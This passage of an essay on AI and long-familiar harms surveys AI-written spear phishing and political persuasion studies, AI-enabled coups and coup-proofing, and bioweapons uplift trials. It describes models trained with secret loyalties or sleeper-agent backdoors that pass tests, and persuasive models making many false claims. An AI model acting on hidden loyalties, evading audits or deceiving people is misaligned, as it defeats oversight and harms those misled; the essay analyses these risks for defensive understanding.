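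An employer who knows only that some employees steal can schedule a surprise audit or a compulsory holiday, but the auditor, or the colleague who covers the absent employee's work, still has to recognise the theft in the records. A tip line depends even more on recognition, because somebody has to notice a particular fraud and decide to report it. Tip lines work because colleagues and customers often know things that an outsider doesn't. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and so uncovered about 24% of all the frauds. A company that replaced most of its accounts department with AI would lose many of the people who might have noticed a fraud.

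Training is meant to make employees better at this, but ACFE's figures are weak evidence that it does. Of the employees who submitted a tip that exposed a fraud, 71% had received fraud training and 29% had not, so ACFE says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit one. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so we would expect a figure close to 71% even if the training had no effect.

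A payment can be recalled only if someone recognises the fraud quickly. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion. It froze $679 million, which was 58% of the money in those cases but equal to only about 3% of the losses reported that year. Discovering one fraud can help stop the next. A few weeks after the Missouri case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and raised the alarm, and the sending bank recalled the money.

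Payment limits have a gap that matters more with AI. A limit of $1,000 protects each customer from a large loss, but a swindler who takes $1,000 from each of 10,000 customers still collects $10 million. Until recently, deceiving that many people one by one took a large staff. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes romance-baiting compounds that depend on trafficked or coerced workers, each managing dozens of conversations at once. This labour is expensive and exposes the gangs to the police, so they have a strong reason to replace the workers with a language model if they can.

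### Personal emails at three cents each

*Spear phishing* means sending a phishing email written for a particular person or small group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared spear phishing by AI and by people. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know the study was about phishing. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and recorded who clicked the link in their email.

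| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

The AI searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote an email that drew on the person's projects, interests and colleagues. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants. The human experts wrote one email offering a research collaboration and sent it to everyone in their group.

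With only about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a rate of 54% is about 20 percentage points, so the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone would have given up a password or money. But the AI's more personal emails showed no sign of beating one well-targeted human email. Their main advantage was that a person didn't have to write them. An offer of a research collaboration suits students and academics, but a human expert targeting a whole city would have to write many different emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

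The AI also used human methods. The researchers' instructions to it included the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence (reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity). Honest salespeople use these principles too, so a model that has learned to write good advertisements has learned much of what it needs to write a scam letter.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger field experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They started with little more than the email addresses of about 7,700 people, used them to search for public information about the owners, and had language models turn it into personal messages. The recipients worked at the Technical University of Braunschweig, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The security company Phishing Tackle reported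 that the personal messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, an attacker could write to all 7,700 people for about $230. Phishing Tackle adds that attackers used to save targeted messages for people like finance directors, because each one took so much work.

A smaller study suggests why the personal details help. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants with a moderate knowledge of phishing rated 35 emails written by a language model. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a correlation of −0.49). Emails from more credible senders also seemed less suspicious (−0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were poorly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Personal details seem to work mainly by making the sender look genuine, which is an old way to gain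 a victim's trust.

### Persuasion by volume

A chatbot could mislead people in an ordinary conversation about politics, health or money, not only in a scam. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

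Each model received one of eight instructions. Some named a technique from psychology, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

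Training for persuasion also worked. In one method, the best-of-N sampling described earlier, a scoring program picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This made small and large open models about 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised the score of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

The extra persuasion usually came with more false claims. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.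 That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

The false claims may not have been what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods are more likely a by-product of packing so many claims into a conversation. A swindler, by contrast, needs people to believe one particular lie. The model's listeners still end up believing false things, and an overseer looking for signs of intent to deceive might find none.

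These experiments compared models with one another, so they couldn't show whether people can do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The humans included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

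The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI had been writing messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers also limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

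This is the clearest evidence on whether AI persuades people with new tactics or with old ones applied faster. At human speed, the best AI only matched the best people. If it had been winning with a new tactic, we would expect it to keep part of its lead at the slower pace. Its normal advantage seems to have come from making more claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The debaters also did not improve after studying its methods, although they did make more claims. However, the slowed-down AI held somewhat longer conversations than the debaters, so the comparison was not perfectly equal.

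Knowing the tactic didn't protect the listeners. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned something from false claims as often as from true ones. This fits the older finding that people are bad at detecting lies, and a fast series of plausible claims leaves them even less time to check any of them.

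The AI could also persuade people to give money. In another experiment, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised them by about 7 pence. The charity was real, and the AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, but a swindler could use the same skill to raise money for a fake charity.

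When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections, because a campaign would have to keep people talking to its chatbot to sustain the effect. It is less reassuring about fraud, because the effect has to last only until the victim sends the money.

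Personal information helped a great deal in phishing but hardly at all in political argument, probably because the emails had to convince people that a stranger's message was genuine, while participants in the political experiments had already agreed to a conversation. In both cases the AI used long-known methods at a speed or price that people can't match. The models that invented rival bids in simulated businesses and the scammers in OpenAI's reports also relied on old methods.

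We don't know how much of today's fraud depends on AI. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. They involved invented social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The true figure may be much higher, because a victim who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

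### Models that screen for fraud

Language models are also good at recognising phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails, including some that had fooled people and that the researchers found hard to recognise. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the fully automated phishing emails in the experiment.

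The filter raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the bookkeeper, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3/18, or about 17%. A company that receives 10,000 honest emails a day could accept one false alarm a day, but not 1,700, so we need a much larger test to know whether the filter would be practical.

Some screening tools can also find new examples of old tricks. Heiding and colleagues describe PhishLLM, a detector that uses a language model's information about companies and their web addresses instead of a fixed list of brands to protect. It found six times as many previously unknown phishing pages as traditional methods did. A detector that lists only large banks might miss a fake copy of a small local bank's website, but a language model may have information about the small bank too.

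When automated monitoring catches fraud inside companies, it tends to catch it early. ACFE found that the frauds uncovered by monitoring had typically run for 7 months, compared with 12 for those uncovered through tips. But monitoring was the first to detect only 3% of the frauds, even though 49% of the organisations monitored their data. Not all of this monitoring uses AI, and better models might find more fraud. They would have to do so without raising more false alarms than investigators can handle.

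Heiding and colleagues doubt that defenders will gain as much from AI as attackers, because it raises the profits of phishing so sharply. BIFOLD (2026), the research institute behind the Braunschweig experiment, recommends training people with personalised examples. It also advises organisations to assume that such attacks will compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage an intruder can do through them. If a criminal takes over a supplier's real email account and changes only the bank details in a genuine invoice, a filter may find very few signs of fraud. The phone call to the supplier described earlier would still reveal the change.

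## Coups, where the defence is that people can refuse

Unlike a swindler, who can succeed by deceiving one person, somebody who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to move, officials to keep working and broadcasters to read out the announcement. Any of them may refuse. AI could remove much of this protection while leaving the methods of a coup almost unchanged.

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Powell and Thyne published a widely used list of coups, which they have updated ever since. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, whether or not anyone is killed. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

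### About half of all attempts succeed

The original list contained 457 attempts, 227 of them successful. Noon Post, citing the two researchers, gives a later total of 492, and a dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, finds 245 successes in the data up to 2024. About half of all attempts have therefore succeeded. Attempts have also become rarer, from about seven or eight a year before 2011 to two or three since. These totals are provisional. In August 2026, when Powell and Thyne added a new attempt in Niger, they warned that larger updates would soon bring substantial revisions.

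GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth*, published after a 2023 coup in Niger, attributes the decline partly to the end of the Cold War, which left the superpowers less interested in backing military takeovers. Coups have since become more common again in Africa. By December 2025, soldiers there had taken power 11 times since 2020 and had tried and failed five times, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

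Many plots never get as far as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate registry that starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It can't include conspiracies that nobody discovered, so the true share of plots that end before an attempt is probably higher.

We can thus predict what form coups will take and roughly where to expect them. In early 2022, GZERO Media's analysts judged Niger the West African country most at risk of the next coup. Burkina Faso's army seized power first, that September, and Niger's followed ten months later. The analysts had picked the right sort of country, but nobody could have used their forecast to predict the date of a coup.

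### Officers back the side they expect to win

*Seizing Power* (2014), by Naunihal Singh, presents the leading theory of why some coups succeed, drawing on a study of 471 attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most officers want to avoid fighting their own army, but they want even more to avoid being on the losing side. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, officers on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is winning, and choosing wrongly is extremely dangerous.

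As an invented example, suppose an officer prefers the government. Siding with the government is worth 10 if it survives, siding with the plotters is worth 6 if they win, and backing the loser is worth −20 either way. If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, joining it is worth 6p − 20(1 − p) and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p. Joining is better when p is above 30/56, or about 54%. An officer with no political preference would switch at 50%, so this officer's loyalty raises the threshold by only about four percentage points.

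Plotters therefore try mainly to change what officers expect. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact". The plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides, and if enough officers believe it, it becomes true. High rank helps because a general can give orders to many units and sound like someone who has already won. The plotters' rank is strongly correlated with success.

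The same logic explains why one refusal can matter so much. Suppose ten commanders will each join once enough others have. One needs nobody else to go first, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on. All ten join in turn. Now suppose the third commander becomes slightly more cautious and waits for three others instead of two. The coup stops at two commanders, although nine of the ten feel exactly as they did before. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example to explain riots.)

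### Three days in Moscow

Singh devotes a chapter to the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, which looked almost certain to succeed. The plotters included the vice-president, the defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB, the security service. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at a holiday house in Crimea, sent tanks into Moscow, and announced on television that Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge.

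But the plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. That evening they held a press conference at which the vice-president's hands shook. Soviet state television showed Yeltsin's defiance on the evening news. Any officer watching learned that the plotters had not silenced their main opponent or secured state television.

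Crowds gathered around the parliament, so anyone who attacked it would have to kill civilians. Officers of the KGB's special forces refused to lead the attack, and other commanders stalled. Delay hurt the plotters even where nobody openly refused, because the coup looked less likely to succeed with every hour that passed. On the third day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

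A leader already in office can also try to seize more power, although Powell and Thyne's definition excludes this because nobody is trying to unseat the executive. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024. OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time* (2026) recounts that protesters assembled at once, the National Assembly voted the decree down, and protests continued until the president had been impeached and arrested. Soldiers had entered the Assembly building but did not stop the vote.

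Refusal doesn't explain every failed coup. The 2025 attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, ADF Magazine reports. Neighbouring countries may resist a coup even when a country's own soldiers can't or won't.

### Guards who watch one another

Rulers have long tried to make coordination harder for plotters. James Quinlivan described the standard methods in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers filled important posts with people tied to them by family, sect or region. They built a second armed force under a separate commander alongside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. A general planning a coup in such a country has to win over or defeat the second force and recruit accomplices without alerting any of the agencies.

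Erica De Bruin tested the second-army method in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), using data on security forces in 110 countries. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had a second force, but they were no less common. Creating a new force also raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, presumably because army officers resented it and wanted to act before it grew strong.

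Coup-proofing has other drawbacks. Some rulers rarely let units train together, so that they can't plot, but those units then fight badly together. Rulers who promote loyal officers over able ones get a weak army, a problem researchers call the loyalty-competence tradeoff. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, adds that foreign guards are among the oldest precautions. Byzantine emperors had them, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. Such guards protect whoever is in power, including rulers most of the population wants to remove.

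Democracies rely more on law. German soldiers, for example, must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. In Singh's terms, a rule like this helps partly because everybody knows about it. An officer who expects colleagues to refuse an illegal order has less reason to fear refusing alone. But a soldier who mistakes a lawful order for an illegal one and disobeys it commits an offence, and plotters usually claim that their orders are lawful.

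### The same coup with fewer people

All these precautions depend on a coup needing many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three dangers, which could occur separately or together.

In the simplest case, AI replaces soldiers and officials and is built to obey whoever is in charge. Today, a president who wants to arrest the opposition has to find police officers willing to do it, prosecutors willing to invent charges and clerks willing to process them. If AI systems did these jobs and followed the president's orders, there would be nobody to resign, stall or call a journalist. The order to build such systems might look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

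AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*. Suppose a senior person at an AI company trains a model to behave normally in every test but to serve that person's interests when an opportunity comes. The company then uses the model to help build its next model, and the first passes the loyalty on. Later the armed forces buy the new model, and many systems that appear to serve the state actually serve one person. That person doesn't have to recruit the systems one by one or give them orders that others might overhear.

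Hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment does not show that anyone could build a model that stays reliably and secretly loyal to a person through years of changing events, which is much more complex than responding to a date.

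The remaining danger is that a few people at a company or in a government might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anything their rivals have. They could use it to plan strategy, break into computer systems, design weapons and persuade people, as if they had an enormous staff of experts who never leaked. A conspiracy normally has to be small to stay secret but large to succeed, and exclusive access could let a small one succeed.

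Coup plotters might not need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions (units of several hundred soldiers each) when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. If a small automated force took the capital and looked unstoppable, human officers elsewhere might accept the result, as Singh's theory predicts.

None of this requires a new tactic. The plotters would still detain the leader, take control of communications and announce that they had won. An imitation-trained model could have read about hundreds of such attempts. Even so, a precaution can fail if the people it relies on are gone. In Moscow in 1991, television helped defeat the plotters because the people who ran it showed something the plotters wanted to hide. Gunitsky quotes the head of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, who said with satisfaction that some of its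 presenters do not exist and that nobody will arrest them. Such presenters also won't do what the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022, when she walked onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that states and economies have stayed roughly aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that depends on taxpayers, workers and soldiers has to keep enough of them on its side, but it would have much less reason to if its revenue and labour came from machines.

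Coups therefore only partly support the reply that familiar harms are easier to handle. We can anticipate coups very well, and constitutions have contained precautions against them for centuries. But the defence works only while coups need the cooperation of many people, and studying past coups can't ensure that they always will. This is the clearest case of a defence that depends on human limits, because no person can run a country alone.

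Replacing soldiers with AI models that imitate them faithfully wouldn't restore the defence either. If Singh is right, human officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win, so a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same. The models might also coordinate much better than people. Suppose a plot needs 20 units, and each human commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All 20 obey about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If one model runs every unit, makes the same choice in each and has the same 10% chance of refusing, all 20 obey 90% of the time.

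### Slow armies and rival machines

Armed forces may adopt AI too slowly to create this danger soon. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, explains why the Pentagon finds even small changes difficult. The army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot, and every unmanned system there needs at least one person. AI has made more difference to office work and targeting. An official said that software had raised the number of targets the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a language model had raised it to 5,000.

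In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler argues that rogue AI is unlikely to seize military power. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 foreign bases, and most of its weapons are physically guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million of equipment, and a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it.

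These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could take over the US military by hacking it. They apply less to a human plotter, who may already command some of the troops and can order the equipment changed. Most countries also have much smaller armed forces than the United States. Steckler expects a total war against an equal rival to lower most of the barriers, although some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve. A government that automated its army during such a war would probably be thinking more about the enemy than about a future coup.

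Software can spread much faster than drones. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal generative AI platform gained 1.7 million users in about six months, more than 42% of the defence workforce, and that those users built 100,000 AI agents. Drafting documents is very different from commanding tanks, but officials who process orders can also obstruct them, and AI is already taking over this kind of work.

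A plotter's rivals would have AI too. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (June 2026) observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in capability. If that continues, no company will have exclusive access to a new level of capability for long. Cotra still worries that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months might then matter far more.

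Competition between companies also does little to restrain a government that can use their products. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Plots led by the heads of AI companies account for only about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because governments could foresee and stop them. Most of the risk involves a head of government, for instance one who teams up with a leading AI company. These numbers are largely guesses, as nonplus says, but the reasoning fits what Singh found about rank, since the people best placed to carry out a coup are often responsible for preventing one.

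Gunitsky gives a different reason for doubt, from work with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Automated states still need engineers to build, maintain and retrain their systems, and rulers can't easily judge the engineers' work. A ruler who replaces thousands of untrustworthy officials therefore depends on a few specialists, whom Gunitsky compares to Rome's Praetorian Guard. During a crisis, these specialists could delay an alert by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. Russia already treats such people carefully, and exempted IT workers from its 2022 mobilisation.

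The engineers could stop a coup, but they are a weaker defence than an army whose soldiers might refuse orders. A plotter can bribe, threaten or replace five people more easily than 5,000. Secret sabotage also can't give other people courage, as Yeltsin's speech on the tank did, because they can't see it. Gunitsky expects AI to need engineers only "for the foreseeable future", and an AI researcher Gunitsky consulted was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

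If a country rents its AI, someone abroad may hold the power to refuse. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of its federal government's operations within two years, and American companies will run the country's largest data centre. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month. A foreign supplier could similarly stop a coup by cutting off the plotters' AI, or help one by cutting off the government resisting it.

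### Building AI that refuses

The most promising answer to AI-enabled coups is for AI to take over the role that people would lose, by refusing to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gives the order and whichever side seems to be winning. A model might be much better at this than officers are, and it would then be safer because it did not behave like a typical officer. If the single model in charge of the 20 units refused 99.9% of the time, the plotters' chance of getting all the units to obey would fall from 90% to 0.1%, far below the 12% for human commanders.

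Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write this refusal into their rules for how models behave, and that governments require military and official AI to follow the law. They also want independent experts to audit models for secret loyalties, and companies to protect their models against tampering. To prevent exclusive access, they want companies to disclose what their strongest systems can do and share those capabilities with several independent groups. They say armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, which resembles Quinlivan's parallel armies because a plotter who had corrupted one company's model would still face another's.

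A refusing model has to recognise a coup while it is happening, though. An order to arrest the whole cabinet is suspicious, but plotters can divide their plan into orders that are not, such as moving a battalion across the capital for an exercise, as criminals already divide up malicious software. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in some circumstances, so a model ordered to guard the Assembly that night would have had to decide whether those circumstances existed. A model that refuses too readily may paralyse a legitimate government in an emergency, and a plotter might exploit that by persuading it that the government's defenders were staging a coup.

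Plotters may also have reason to distrust their own AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who seize power with AI make it easy for a misaligned system to take that power, because they have to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose power to a misaligned AI, which would be worse for everyone.

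Whether a model refuses depends on the people who train it, so someone outside that group has to be able to check. Little in recent American policy provides for this. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. If a chief executive had trained a model to be secretly loyal, the board responsible for detecting that loyalty might well include the chief executive.

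## Weapons, where the danger is knowledge rather than conduct

Very few people ever try to build a weapon that could kill thousands of strangers. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. A model that imitates people faithfully should therefore almost never decide to build such a weapon. Imitation is more reassuring here than it was for fraud or lying, which happen every day.

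But a model can help with an attack even if it has no tendency to attack anyone itself. Its training data includes a lot of science useful for making weapons, and users can ask about it. Suppose a billion people use a model and one in ten million of them, or 100 people, wants to kill on a large scale. How dangerous the model is when they use it depends on what information it learned in training and whether it will give them that information. It depends very little on how often the model would build a weapon unprompted.

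Faithful imitation may make this problem worse. A virologist can ask a stranger with an odd question why they want to know. But scientists write textbooks and papers for readers they will mostly never meet, so a model that learns to predict such text learns to explain things to anyone. It also learns from all the specialists at once, and Anthropic observes that language models can develop a breadth of knowledge that human experts struggle to match. Even if a model copied each specialist perfectly, it could give one user the knowledge of a team that the user could never have recruited.

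### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did recruit such a team. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a long project on the cult's weapons. The researchers interviewed key cult members, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) concentrates on the cult's considerable difficulties.

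In the early 1990s Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan, assets usually put at hundreds of millions of dollars, and its own land and companies. Several senior members had scientific training, including Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work and had studied virology as a graduate student. Over several years the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released the results in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these releases killed nobody. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later found that the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in vaccines.

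The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent that chemists had known since the 1930s. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult had planned to do far more harm and had built a large factory to make sarin, but the factory never worked properly.

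CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) records how Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes at the launch of the report's first edition. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Endo's training was in viruses.

The police had nine months between the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks. Investigators identified the sarin within days, but they suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma. Aum was a registered religious organisation, which made the police cautious about investigating it, and making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan. The biological attacks had left no victims, so nobody had reason to investigate them. By early 1995 the police did suspect the cult and were preparing a raid, but Aum attacked first.

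Sarin was a familiar weapon, and this group had already used it once. That familiarity helped the chemists who analysed the samples and the doctors who treated the victims, but it was not enough for the police to identify who was responsible.

### Written instructions and practised hands

Researchers who think that written instructions are the easy part often cite Aum's failures. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares Aum with the Soviet, American and other state programmes. She argues that much of the success of laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Soviet specialists who moved a process to a new site could take years to get it working again, even with the documents and help from experienced colleagues. Secrecy makes it harder for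 people to learn from one another because they can't talk freely.

If this is right, a model that has learned everything written on a subject still lacks much of what an attacker needs. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. They estimate that learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, which a great many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

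Basic skills are common, given the number of graduates, but Aum had those skills, along with money and several years, and still failed. Aum was one badly run cult, though, so we can't infer from its failure how often a better-run group would fail.

Jia and colleagues also separate three kinds of tacit knowledge, and a model should affect each differently. The first is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, which a model that answers follow-up questions may be able to supply. The second is muscle memory, which still takes practice. The third is knowledge spread across a team, where a model's effect falls somewhere in between because it can give the advice an absent colleague would have given but can't do that colleague's lab work.

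### Eight weeks in the laboratory

By early 2025, models already did very well on written virology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which 57 virologists helped write, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties. But the test only measures answers to written questions, and a person who gets good advice may still make mistakes when following it in the lab.

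That summer the research group Active Site ran the largest public test of whether the advice helps in the laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. Three core tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus.

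Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The individual steps are more informative. Of the people with AI, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became surer that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less sure that it had. Both groups rated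 YouTube as the most useful resource.

This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley less than it first seems to, because the advice that hardly anyone could carry out was often wrong rather than expert-level. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, so it looked as though a lack of manual skill had stopped the rest. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29).

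The higher figure may slightly overstate beginners' ability, because those who chose well were perhaps also more careful in the lab. Still, much of the apparent skill barrier was bad advice, which is hard for a beginner to recognise. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

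This trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, after the companies had moved on to newer models. METR notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

Machines may also take over some of the handwork. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner points out that the demonstrations don't show a beginner could do dangerous work there. But if this approach spreads, more of the skill will come from the laboratory and less from the person who places the request, so checking who places requests will matter more.

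### People who already know some biology

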